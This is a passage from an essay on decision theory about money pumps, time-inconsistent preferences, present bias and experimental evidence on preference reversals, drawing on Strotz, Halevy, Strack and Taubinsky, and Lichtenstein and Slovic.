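As the Stanford Encyclopedia spells out, the argument assumes that the goods can be combined with money and that each swap is worth some payment to her, however much she has already paid. It also assumes that the A she has at the end is the same option as the A she had at the start. If she is allowed to count A at two dates as two options, she can deny this, and sometimes she would be right.

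The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives a similar example of a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so spends a lot of time and money on taxis. But suppose she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend her weekends in San Jose. Then these trips are her normal week, and she pays the fares gladly. Like the agent in the table, she ends each week back where she began and £3 poorer, but nobody has exploited her, because she got something out of being in each city at the time she was there.

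To tell the two cases apart, we could ask whether the agent would buy the whole round trip in advance. Suppose the traveller's week has three parts, and each is worth £5 to her if she is in the right city and £2 if she isn't. Staying in Berkeley all week is then worth 5 + 2 + 2 = £9. Travelling is worth £12 after £3 in fares. Without the fares it is worth £15, which is £6 more than staying, so she should be willing to pay up to £6 for a weekly pass. Now suppose that A, B and C are postage stamps, and the collector only cares which one she ends up with. If the dealer offers to take £3 and leave her with stamp A, she will refuse.

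Unlike redescription alone, this test can produce evidence against the agent. It offers her two whole sequences on the same day, so we can observe which one she refuses. If the collector insists that she enjoys the swapping, we can offer her the full round of swaps for £3, and if she turns it down, we have some reason not to believe her.

The test is imperfect. The traveller may refuse a pass because she could fall ill on Thursday, or because she likes to decide at the last minute. A refundable pass would remove only the first reason. Accepting the pass can be misleading too. Someone who, by her Monday ranking, would happily spend the whole week in Berkeley might still buy the pass because she expects to feel differently later. She would then be deferring to her future tastes rather than acting on one lasting ranking of dated options.

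The test also cannot distinguish circular preferences from a change of mind. If the agent refuses the round trip on Monday and then pays for each part of it as it comes, we know she makes trades she would not have approved in advance. Her preferences may have been circular all along, or consistent within each day but different from one day to the next.

### Charging an agent whose ranking changes

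Suppose a woman has a ticket for a concert on Saturday. On Tuesday she decides she would prefer a play on the same evening, and she pays a dealer £1 to exchange the ticket. On Wednesday she prefers the concert again and pays £1 to change back. Her ranking is transitive on each day. But unlike the traveller, she can't say that she enjoyed the play in the meantime, since both tickets are for Saturday. She ends up with her original ticket and £2 less, and she wouldn't have preferred that on either day to having the same ticket and the £2.

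If she has done something irrational, it is hard to say when. She would have to be breaking a requirement that *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls irreducibly diachronic, meaning that someone can break it without breaking any requirement about how things should be at a single time. Some philosophers deny that there are any such requirements.

The best-known denial is in Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality*, which holds that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's. One of his arguments uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can use each copy's evidence to work out what she ought to believe,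 without first deciding whether she is the same person as the woman in New York. He concludes that the requirements of rationality should not mention being the same person over time.

That paper is only about belief, but according to Lenman's review, *Reasons without Humans*, his book makes the claim for all requirements of rationality. On this view, the woman on Tuesday and the woman on Wednesday are like two friends who share a ticket and disagree about music. The dealer would earn £2 from the friends too, and we wouldn't call either of them irrational. DiGiovanni likewise argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that, given what your earlier self has already done, your later self has no obligation to choose so that the two of you together avoid a loss.

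An obvious problem is that most goals take time. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which requires a student to pick a subject and stick to it for years. For beliefs, Hedden answers that rules about single moments produce coherence over time as a by-product. He imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without new evidence. Frank is still irrational on Hedden's view, because the same evidence requires the same beliefs, so at least some of his opinions must not fit his evidence.

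It is less clear that this works for preferences. If Humeans are right that no preference is irrational on its own, nothing like evidence requires a person's tastes to stay the same from Tuesday to Wednesday. On the time-slice view, the ticket holder would then not be irrational at all, though Frank is. That may be right for concerts and plays, but it is harder to accept for a student who changes her subject every week and never graduates.

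### Seeing the dealer coming

A more practical reply is that the ticket holder should have thought ahead. DiGiovanni notes that an earlier self can predict what her later self will do, and so refuse an offer that looks good in the short term. Suppose that on Tuesday the woman knows she will want the concert again on Wednesday. If she exchanges her ticket, she will change it back and end up at the concert with £2 less than if she had kept it. She would like to see the play, but she knows she won't end up there either way, so she keeps her ticket and pays the dealer nothing.

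If she couldn't have predicted the change, the charge against her is weaker. She may well lose the £2, but she was never certain to, because she might just as easily have still preferred the play on Tuesday. If the dealer could predict the change and she couldn't, he made his money because he knew something she didn't.

However, foresight can also cost money. Suppose she expects to change her mind only once, wanting the concert on Monday and the play from Tuesday onwards. On Monday she pays £1 to have her name printed on the concert ticket so that it can't be exchanged. On Saturday she goes to the concert with £1 less. On both Monday and Tuesday she would have preferred to this outcome going to the concert and keeping the £1, which she could have done by leaving the ticket alone. Her choices together wasted £1, although each was sensible given what she wanted and expected at the time.

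For the agent whose preferences are circular at every moment, the result depends on the dealer. Say he goes away as soon as she refuses an offer. She swaps A for C, but then refuses B, because she can see that she would go on to swap B for A, and she prefers C to A. She has paid £1 for something she wanted more. But say he will make exactly three offers whatever she answers, each for the thing she prefers to what she has. We can work backwards from the end:

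- At the last offer she accepts, as there is nothing more to think about.
- At the second offer, refusing means that she will end up one step further round the circle, and accepting means two steps. She always prefers the later step, so she accepts.
- At the first offer, refusing means two steps and accepting means three. She accepts again, and three steps from A is A.

She has paid £3 to get back to where she was, and she foresaw this throughout. Each step has to be worth more than £1 to her. Thinking ahead led her into the money pump because she followed her preferences at every stage.

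### Advice only for those who want to be steady

She could have escaped by not following her preferences at one of those stages. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, builds on this possibility to argue that the money pump proves less than people think. Decision theorists usually judge an agent's choices by her preferences among outcomes. Thoma argues that the money pump argument fails by that standard, and every trade did give the agent something she preferred to what she had. We feel something has gone wrong because we assume the trades frustrated her more basic desires, such as a desire for money.

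If an agent is judged by her basic desires, being pumped is often irrational. But she can avoid it and keep her circular preferences most of the time, either by turning down one swap she would prefer to make or by adjusting her preferences while the dealer is around. According to Thoma, these solutions are objectionable only to an agent who wants her choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. Thoma concludes that the main requirements of decision theory, including transitivity and always choosing what one most prefers, apply to agents with that desire, and that rationality is more permissive for everyone else.

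This seems a better account of the examples than a flat ban on circular choices or on changing one's mind. The student's goal of getting a degree gives her a reason to be fairly steady about her subject, but not about tea and coffee. However, that reason supports only as much stability as the degree needs, which is much less than decision theory requires.

A person can also want stability on Monday and lose that desire by Tuesday. If the ticket holder loses it along with her taste for the concert, then on Thoma's account the requirement no longer applies to her on the day she goes back to the dealer, which is when her Monday self would have wanted it to apply. The desire is also hard for an observer to identify. Paying on Monday to have her name printed on the concert ticket doesn't show that she wants to be steady, since she may only want to hear the concert. Being willing to pay for the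 printing whichever ticket she had would be better evidence.

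## Preferences that reverse as the chosen date approaches

Some changes of plan are predictable, as when a person resolves to start saving next month and then spends the money when the month arrives. The economist Robert Strotz studied such cases in 1955, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He asked whether someone who chooses a plan of consumption, and is free to reconsider it later, will "abide by it or disobey it." The paper opens with the lines from the Odyssey in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz wanted to explain both spendthrifts and people who deliberately restrict what they can do with their money later.

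His answer depends on discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it.

### Constant discounting and present bias

In the standard model, exponential discounting, every extra day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. On day s, a plan that gives consumption cₜ on each day t is worth

Uₛ = the sum over t ≥ s of δᵗ⁻ˢ × u(cₜ),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the choice is between £100 on day 10 and £110 on day 11, and utility is simply the amount of money. On day 0, the two sums are worth 100δ¹⁰ and 110δ¹¹. On day 10 they are worth 100 and 110δ. Both values have grown by the same factor, so their order is the same. If δ is 0.95, she plans to wait for the £110 and does wait. If δ is below about 0.91, she plans to take the £100 and takes it.

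Strotz saw that people who do not discount at a constant rate will often revise their plans. The most common model of such people is the beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It adds a second number, β, which reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate:

Uₛ = u(cₛ) + β × the sum over t > s of δᵗ⁻ˢ × u(cₜ).

If β is below 1, the agent is present-biased. For example, if β is 0.7 and δ is 1, she gives today full weight and every later day 70 per cent of that weight.

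| Day on which she judges | Value of £100 on day 10 | Value of £110 on day 11 | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 70 | 77 | £110 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 77 | £100 |

She still prefers the £110 on day 9, when both sums lie in the future. On day 10 the £100 becomes immediate, its value jumps from 70 to 100, and she changes her mind. She would do the same if the smaller sum were anything between £77 and £110. A much weaker bias can also produce a reversal. *Time preference*, a textbook chapter, sets both β and δ at 0.95 per week and compares $100 now with $110 next week. The $100 is worth more, by 100 to 99.28, but if both payments are a week further off, the $110 is worth more, by 94.31 to 90.25.

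### One rule and two rankings

An agent with beta-delta preferences uses the same formula on day 0 and day 10, giving full weight to the present and 70 per cent to everything later. If we describe her options by how long she has to wait, her ranking doesn't change either. On day 0, as on day 10, she would take £100 now over £110 tomorrow. Her ranking changes only if we describe the options by date, and we then need one ranking for day 0 and another for day 10. So it is not obvious whether she has one goal or two.

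Two customers who both want the last loaf in a shop can each say "I want it for myself", but they can't both get what they want, because "myself" refers to a different person each time. Similarly, "now" refers to a different day each time the agent with present bias chooses, so her preferences can conflict even if she describes them in the same words. On day 0 she would pay up to £7 for an arrangement that guaranteed her the £110, but on day 10 she would pay up to £23 to get out of it.

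An agent whose preferences reverse as the chosen date approaches has two goals if a goal is an outcome she tries to bring about, and she would spend money on each to defeat the other. She has one goal if a goal is a rule for evaluating outcomes. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, which fits her under either definition. I would count two goals when asking what she is trying to achieve on a given day, but we need the single rule to predict when she will switch.

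The single rule also makes predictions that could be wrong, unlike a separate, unconstrained ranking for each date. With β below 1, she can switch from the larger, later sum to the smaller, earlier one as the date approaches, but never the other way. *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency* reports four studies in which people did switch the other way. They preferred the smaller, sooner outcome in advance but decided to wait for the larger one when the smaller became available, which present bias can't explain.

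### Three properties of choices over time

Much of the evidence for reversals comes from experiments that vary the delays without waiting for time to pass. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when the experimenters shortened both delays. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in which thirsty subjects chose between juice now and twice as much in five minutes. Sixty per cent took the juice now. When the experimenters delayed both options by another 20 minutes, only 30 per cent chose the smaller amount.

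Nobody in these comparisons abandons a plan. To see what they leave out, we need three choices between £100 and £110 a day later:

- **The opening choice.** On day 0, she chooses between £100 today and £110 tomorrow.
- **The plan.** On day 0, she chooses between £100 on day 10 and £110 on day 11.
- **The final choice.** On day 10, she chooses between £100 today and £110 tomorrow.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three properties that relate these choices. Stationarity means that, at a fixed decision date, delaying two future rewards by the same amount doesn't change how the tea drinker ranks them, so her opening choice agrees with her plan. Time invariance means her ranking stays the same when the decision date and the reward dates all move by the same amount, so her opening choice agrees with her final choice. Time consistency means here that her plan agrees with her final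 choice, and she violated it when she paid to change her Friday order.

Any two of these properties imply the third. If her opening choice agrees with both her plan and her final choice, for example, the plan and the final choice must agree with each other. The general proof moves the dates in the same way. Let ≻ₛ again be strict preference on day s, and suppose she satisfies time invariance and time consistency. For any rewards x and y and any shift of k days,

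(x, t) ≻ₛ (y, u) if and only if (x, t + k) ≻ₛ₊ₖ (y, u + k), by time invariance,

which holds if and only if (x, t + k) ≻ₛ (y, u + k), by time consistency.

The first and last comparisons are both made on day s, and together they say that her preferences are stationary.

| Agent | Opening choice | Plan | Final choice | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts exponentially, δ = 0.95 | £110 | £110 | £110 | All three |
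| Has present bias, β = 0.7 | £100 | £110 | £100 | Time invariance only |
| Is unexpectedly short of cash on day 10 | £110 | £110 | £100 | Stationarity only |
| Distrusts the payer at first | £100 | £110 | £110 | Time consistency only |

The distrustful agent doesn't discount for delay. On day 0 she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the payer is a fraud who will never pay anything after today. An immediate £100 is worth 100 to her and £110 tomorrow is worth 77, so she takes the £100. For days 10 and 11 she compares 70 with 77 and plans to wait. The agent with present bias assigns the same values, so no question about money asked on day 0 alone would distinguish the two. But if the payer turns up with the money on day 10, she knows he is honest, compares 100 with 110, and waits as planned.

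*Time consistency and stationarity*, a philosophical essay, gives an example that involves no risk. Someone likes an occasional glass of wine, but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she would like some today. She also knows she will have wine in nine days, so she would rather not have any in ten. Her preferences violate stationarity, but they are time consistent because on day 10 she will still not want wine.

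The essay uses this drinker to question time invariance, which seems to say only that someone's basic tastes don't change. Hers haven't changed, since on both days she wants wine if the days around it are dry, and not if she had some the day before. She violates time invariance only because the definition ignores what she drinks on other days. The essay argues that if we describe her options as whole sequences that include the past, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity. Halevy writes that he doesn't assume a reward's value is independent of what comes before and after it, but according to the essay he assumes this implicitly. The essay seems right about this case, because the definition treats wine after a dry day and wine after a glass the night before as the same option, and they are different options to her.

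Where the definitions apply, stationarity means that discounting must be exponential. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) relates the size of a violation of stationarity to how far the person's discounting is from some exponential form. An economist who assumes that people are time consistent and time invariant therefore also assumes exponential discounting, perhaps without meaning to.

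### Halevy's experiment

Halevy put versions of the three choices to economics students at the University of British Columbia. He ran the experiment in weekly tutorials that they already had to attend, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. Each student chose repeatedly between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, both for an immediate $100 and for $100 in four weeks. The amount at which she switched to waiting measured her impatience. Four weeks later she chose again, with the delayed $100 now immediate. Her earlier and later answers about that $100 had an equal chance of determining what she was paid.

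The main experiment produced usable answers from 117 students. If we require the switching points to match exactly, they divide as follows.

| Properties satisfied | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 35% |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 21% |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 13% |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 10% |
| None | 24 | 21% |

Of the students, 56 (48 per cent) were time consistent, and the share rises to 60 per cent if differences of a dollar don't count. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had stationary preferences, so an experiment held on a single day would not have detected their inconsistency. Its results would also have wrongly suggested that the 15 students who were consistent but not stationary were inconsistent.

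Present bias explains these results poorly. A student who fits the beta-delta model should be time invariant and more impatient about immediate payments than distant ones. Only 3 of the 117 students fit, and ignoring one-dollar differences doesn't raise that number. Among the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient than they had planned and 24 became less impatient, a split that could be due to chance.

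The students might have matched their two answers just to hedge against the random draw between them. Halevy checked this with 59 other students, who didn't know they would choose again and whose payment depended only on the later choices. Of these, 42 per cent were consistent, and 5 fitted the present-bias pattern.

Many of the inconsistent students may have needed cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the two dates. Only 4 of them were time invariant, and 18 were among the 37 students who became more impatient than planned. A student who is broke in week 4 may want the same things as she did in week 0. Some researchers raise a related objection to money experiments, that models of discounting describe trade-offs between experiences, whereas people can spend a payment whenever they like. But even without those 25 students, 41 of the remaining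 92 were inconsistent, so a need for cash can't explain all the inconsistency.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

An agent whose ranking will change may or may not know it. A naive agent expects to follow the plan she likes best today. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts her later choices and picks the best of the plans she would actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning.

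In the example with £100 and £110, the naive and sophisticated choosers both prefer on day 0 to wait for the £110. The naive chooser sees no reason to pay for a guarantee that she will wait. The sophisticated chooser knows she will otherwise take the £100 when it becomes available, so she would pay up to £7 to prevent that.

Their behaviour can differ more than this. Suppose someone has to fill in a form on one of four days, and the effort required is 10 on day 1, 12 on day 2, 15 on day 3 and 22 on day 4. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1 again. On day 1 the naive chooser compares 10 now with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 and puts it off until tomorrow. On day 2 she compares 12 with 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 and puts it off again. On day 3 she compares 15 with 0.7 × 22 = 15.4 and fills in the form.

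The sophisticated chooser knows on day 1 that if she waits, she will end up doing the form on day 3. Viewed from day 1, the burden of doing it then is 10.5, compared with 10 for doing it immediately, so she does it immediately.

Freeman shows how extra opportunities to do a task can reveal a person's type, even if she doesn't use them. We can see this by removing one of the days.

| Days on which she can do the form | Naive chooser | Sophisticated chooser |
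|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Day 3 | Day 1 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Day 2 | Day 2 |

Adding day 2 to the second row makes the naive chooser finish later, because she waits on day 1 expecting to finish on day 2, but does not finish then either. The sophisticated chooser finishes earlier when day 3 is added to the third row, because she knows she would be tempted to wait until then.

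These two people have the same preferences, costs and discounting. They differ only in what they believe about themselves, so an observer who inferred their goals from their finishing dates would wrongly conclude that their goals differ. People solving different problems can also behave the same way. *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) discusses the case of logarithmic utility, in which naive and sophisticated people save the same amount. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which both types choose the same plan, and somebody with unchanging tastes could have chosen it too. The person then never revises her plan, even though her tastes change.

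Finishing dates are also much less informative when the observer doesn't know the costs. Someone who completes the form on day 3 may have been procrastinating, or day 3 may have been her first free afternoon. Heidhues and Strack, in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), show that completion times alone can't reveal how people discount. Knowing how much they would pay to be allowed to continue later helps, but for a sophisticated person with utility linear in money, this gives only a range of values for β and δ.

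### When a change of plan may come from new information

Ainslie, writing on self-control, describes impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's usual standards, "in the absence of any new information about its value". That last condition is hard to check, because people find out how hungry, tired or busy they are between making a plan and carrying it out.

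In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for delivery in a week. About 50 per cent chose the healthy one. A week later the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20 per cent chose the healthy one. Far more people switched to the unhealthy snack than away from it.

Economists often cite this result as a standard case of time inconsistency. The *Time Preferences* slides give the usual reason why day-to-day changes in taste can't explain it. Such changes should make people switch in both directions at random, but the switches went mostly one way.

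Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that this reasoning is mistaken. They imagine a population in which, on any given day, each person has an 80 per cent chance of slightly preferring the unhealthy snack, by 1 unit of utility. With a 20 per cent chance she has been overeating and craves something healthy, and then prefers the healthy snack by 5 units. If she doesn't know a week ahead which it will be, the unhealthy snack's expected advantage is

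0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2.

She therefore orders the healthy snack. On the day, she has an 80 per cent chance of wanting to switch.

To match the figures in the study, suppose that 38 per cent of people don't know in advance how they will feel on the day and the other 62 per cent do. Everyone in the first group orders the healthy snack, and so does a fifth of the second, so about 50 per cent of people order it (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). On the day, 20 per cent want it. About 30 per cent of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, although everyone has had the same goals throughout.

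Someone deciding a week ahead whether to carry an umbrella might well say yes, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing. On most days the sky would turn out to be clear and she would prefer to leave the umbrella at home. Nearly all her reversals would go in the same direction, but they would not show weakness of will. Her plan depends on how much is at stake in each kind of weather, while the number of reversals depends only on how often each kind occurs.

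### Which reversals rule out a stable goal

Strack and Taubinsky then ask what such an experiment would have to find to rule out time consistency. They consider one agent, or many identical ones, whose ranking of the options at time 0 is known. At time 1 the agent learns something, such as how hungry she is, and her ranking then depends on it. They even assume the observer knows exactly how often each ranking occurs at time 1. The agent has a stable goal, in their sense, if a single utility function for options and circumstances produces all her time-1 rankings, and her time-0 ranking follows from the correct average of those utilities.

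Their main theorem concerns options that lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do this week. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete ranking at time 0, and that her time-1 preferences are strict and single-peaked, which means that she has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Her choices are then compatible with a stable goal unless she ranks two options one way at time 0 and the opposite way at time 1 *with certainty*. The published appendix calls this a sure direct preference reversal.

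With only two options, preferences are always single-peaked, and a short calculation shows why the theorem holds. Let p be the chance that she prefers the unhealthy snack on the day, by 1 unit. Ordering the healthy one in advance makes sense if, when she prefers the healthy one, she does so by more than p/(1 − p) units. That is more than 4 units if p is 80 per cent, and more than 99 units if p is 99 per cent. A large enough number exists unless p is 100 per cent. Strack and Taubinsky (2021, working-paper version) say they know of no study with a reversal that occurs every time.

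The theorem's main weakness as a defence of real people is that it puts no limit on how strong a craving can be. If 99 people in 100 went back on their orders, we could call them consistent only by believing that the hundredth wanted an apple a hundred times as much as the others wanted chocolate. It would be more reasonable to conclude that most of them were inconsistent, but that conclusion would rest on what we know about appetites, since the choices alone don't rule out such a craving. When 80 per cent go back on their orders, the required craving isn't absurd.

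The theorem needs two qualifications. If the observer knows only part of the time-0 ranking, the choices must also avoid cycles that alternate between what the agent prefers at time 0 and what she is certain to prefer at time 1. And if preferences are not single-peaked, lotteries can reveal an inconsistency that no pair of options reveals. Strack and Taubinsky construct an example in which an agent has six options, numbered from worst to best at time 0, and two possible rankings at time 1. No two options are certain to switch order, but at time 0 she prefers a random draw from options 2, 4 and 6 to a random draw from 1, 3 and 5, and at time 1 she is certain to prefer the second draw.

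### One record of work and many values of beta

Experimenters often want to measure someone's present bias as well as detect it. One method is to ask people to divide unpleasant work between two dates, then let them revise the division when the first date arrives. In Strack and Taubinsky's simplified example, a worker plans at time 0 to do half of a job at time 1 and half at time 2. At time 1 she does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These numbers roughly match those from an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger.

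A person with no present bias can still look as if she procrastinates a little. Suppose that doing a share x of a job takes her θx² of effort, where θ measures how burdensome work is at that time. She expects θ to be 1 at both times, so she plans an even split. At time 1 she learns that θ will be either 0.5 or 1.5 at time 2. She does a third of the job now if it will be 0.5, and three fifths if it will be 1.5. When the two are equally likely, she does 47 per cent at time 1 on average, slightly less than she planned. If the news had been about θ at time 1 instead, she would have done either two thirds or two fifths then, which averages 53 per cent.

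A consistent worker may do more or less work on average than she planned, depending on what she learns after planning. Any estimate of β therefore requires an assumption about what she learns. Strack and Taubinsky model the disutility of doing x units of work as θxᵞ, which rises more steeply when γ is larger, and calculate β under several assumptions that all fit the same record exactly.

| What the worker learns at time 1 | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
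|---|---|---|
| How burdensome work is at both times, independently | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how burdensome it will be at time 2 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how burdensome it is at time 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| That it is 10% worse now, and so about 15% worse later | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| That it is 10% worse now, and so about 5% worse later | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The last two rows come from one formula. Let m and v be the mean and variance of log(x/(1 − x)), which are about −0.2 and 0.25 in this record, and let α be 1.5 or 0.5 according to how strongly a bad time 1 predicts a bad time 2. Then

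log β = (γ − 1)m + ½(γ − 1)²v × (1 + α)/(α − 1).

With γ = 3 and α = 1.5, the right-hand side is −0.4 + 2.5 = 2.1, so β is about 8.17. With α = 0.5, it is −0.4 − 1.5 = −1.9, so β is about 0.15. Strack and Taubinsky point out that β grows without limit as α approaches 1 from above and shrinks towards 0 as α approaches 1 from below.

A β of 8 would mean that she minds tomorrow's work eight times as much as today's, and we can probably dismiss it. But even among the milder rows, some imply that she has a present bias and others don't. For the actual experiment, Strack and Taubinsky find that any β from 0.66 to 1.12 is possible, even after leaving out the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates.

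If people learned nothing important between the two dates, every revision would reflect how they discount, and their revisions should be similar when they repeat the experiment. Eighty people in the Augenblick study repeated it, and the correlation between their two estimates of β was −0.08. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people can explain at most about 2 per cent of the variation in revisions. This is good evidence that something else was changing, but it doesn't rule out present bias, because if everyone had the same β of 0.8, their estimates would still differ only because of what each person had learned.

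### Commitment as evidence

A sophisticated person with present bias would like to restrict her later choices, while a consistent person gains nothing from doing so. It therefore seems that experimenters could tell the two apart by offering a commitment contract, which removes options or penalises people for changing their plans.

In the Augenblick study, people who wanted such a restriction had lower estimates of β, averaging 0.86 in the first round compared with 0.96 for the others. But Strack and Taubinsky find in a working paper that combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't determine β. Values from 0.44 to 1.11 remain possible for those who wanted the restriction, and values from 0.73 to 1.13 for the others.

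Someone with a strong present bias may refuse a commitment contract because she doesn't know how busy she will be and wants to stay flexible. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, followed people's plans over several dates and found that both reversals and demand for flexibility were widespread. People also sign contracts by mistake or out of confusion. Someone with β above 1, who puts too much weight on the future by her earlier standards, may want a contract to stop her from working too hard too soon.

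Paying a substantial price to remove an option is better evidence than ticking a box, but we can learn little from a refusal, particularly from naive people, who expect to keep their plans without help.

### Measuring inconsistency

Suppose the people in the snack study had also said how much money they would give up to get the snack they preferred. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who would pay $1 in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by $1 and a 20 per cent chance of preferring the healthy one by $5. On average the healthy snack is then worth

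0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20

more to her than the unhealthy one. If she were consistent, she would have offered 20 cents in advance, so she has overvalued the healthy snack by the standard of her later preferences. The prices show how strong her preferences are, which a bare choice between snacks does not.

The same method can measure β. Suppose someone with a β of 0.7 asks for £7 to do an hour's work in a week's time, with payment well after the work is done. Both the work and the payment are in the future, so β reduces both equally and doesn't affect her price. On the day, the work is immediate but the payment isn't, so she will ask for £7 / 0.7 = £10. Learning more about how tiring the work is may raise or lower her price on a particular day, but the average is still £10. Dividing the advance price by the average later price gives β. Strack and Taubinsky think an experiment by Augenblick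 and Matthew Rabin, which used wages in this way, comes close to meeting the necessary conditions.

The method works only if money is a stable measure of value. The value of the payment must not depend on the snack or the work, and the experimenter must know how utility varies with the amount, which is a reasonable assumption for small sums. Most importantly, the person must not learn anything between the two dates that changes what the payment is worth to her. Large payments soon after the decision are unsuitable because she may run out of cash in the meantime, as some of Halevy's students apparently did. Work due in a year could be used instead of money, because a week is unlikely to change her view of how unpleasant it will be.

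Experimenters could also ask for a plan that depends on the circumstances. A week ahead, they could ask which snack each person would want if hungry and which after a large lunch, then record how hungry she was on the day. If someone said she would want the apple even when hungry, but then took the chocolate because she was hungry, new information about her hunger could not explain the switch, since her plan had already allowed for it. Strack and Taubinsky note that consistency is a much more demanding requirement when the observer can see both the circumstances and such plans, but that experiments on reversals don't usually collect this information.

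Even a clear failure of these tests wouldn't prove that her ranking had changed. She may have wanted the apple all along but found it too much effort to resist the chocolate in front of her. Strack and Taubinsky acknowledge that models in which self-control takes effort could explain the same choices.

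## Reversals within a single session

Over a week, people can get hungry, run out of money or learn how tiring a job is, so a change of plan may only reflect new circumstances or information. A reversal is much harder to explain that way when someone ranks A above B and then B above A within an hour, at the same desk and with the same information about both.

Dating her preferences would still remove the contradiction, but nothing she cares about differs between 2:10 and 2:50, and the dates give us no reason to expect her to choose B rather than A at three o'clock. In the best-known reversals of this kind, we can use the experimenter's questions to predict which way people will switch, without knowing the time.

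### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets such as this one:

- **The likely bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average, the likely bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and stated the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the likely bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet.

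Two more experiments changed the kind of price and the stakes. The percentages here follow from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Subjects | Price they stated | Stakes | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the likely bet | Priced the likely bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
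| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

Expected utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because someone who pays for a bet has less money whether she wins or loses. Reversals were more common with selling prices, where the theory allows none.

Carelessness does not explain the reversals well. In the third experiment, students made each choice three times, and before the last one the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They then played the bets for up to $8. Neither does indifference explain the reversals well. In the first experiment, students who had chosen the likely bet rated the strength of their preference at about 3.1 out of 4, whether or not they later reversed it.

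Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random slips could account for the results. Their model assumes that a share p of answers come from a true preference for the likely bet, and that people sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Under these assumptions, the four observed proportions determine p(1 − p). In the first experiment its value is 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

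After the third experiment, the experimenter interviewed the 11 students whose preferences had reversed and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after he described a money pump, in which he would sell them the long shot, swap it for the likely bet and buy that back for less. The other two refused, insisting that all their answers reflected their true feelings. Assigning the preferences to different times doesn't remove the inconsistency for these two, since they stood by both rankings at the same time.

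The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear in a properly run economic experiment. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they compared subjects on a flat payment with subjects who would play out one of their decisions for money. After choosing the likely bet, subjects reversed 56 per cent of the time on the flat payment and 70 per cent of the time when playing for money. Incentives clearly did not eliminate reversals, but the higher rate doesn't prove that they make people less consistent, because the rate can change merely because incentives alter who chooses the likely bet.

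### Three explanations of the reversal

Suppose a student chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but would sell the likely bet for $3.80 and the long shot for $6. If each price is what the bet is worth to her, her preferences are intransitive because they form a circle. She prefers the likely bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $6, prefers $6 to $3.80, and values $3.80 the same as the likely bet.

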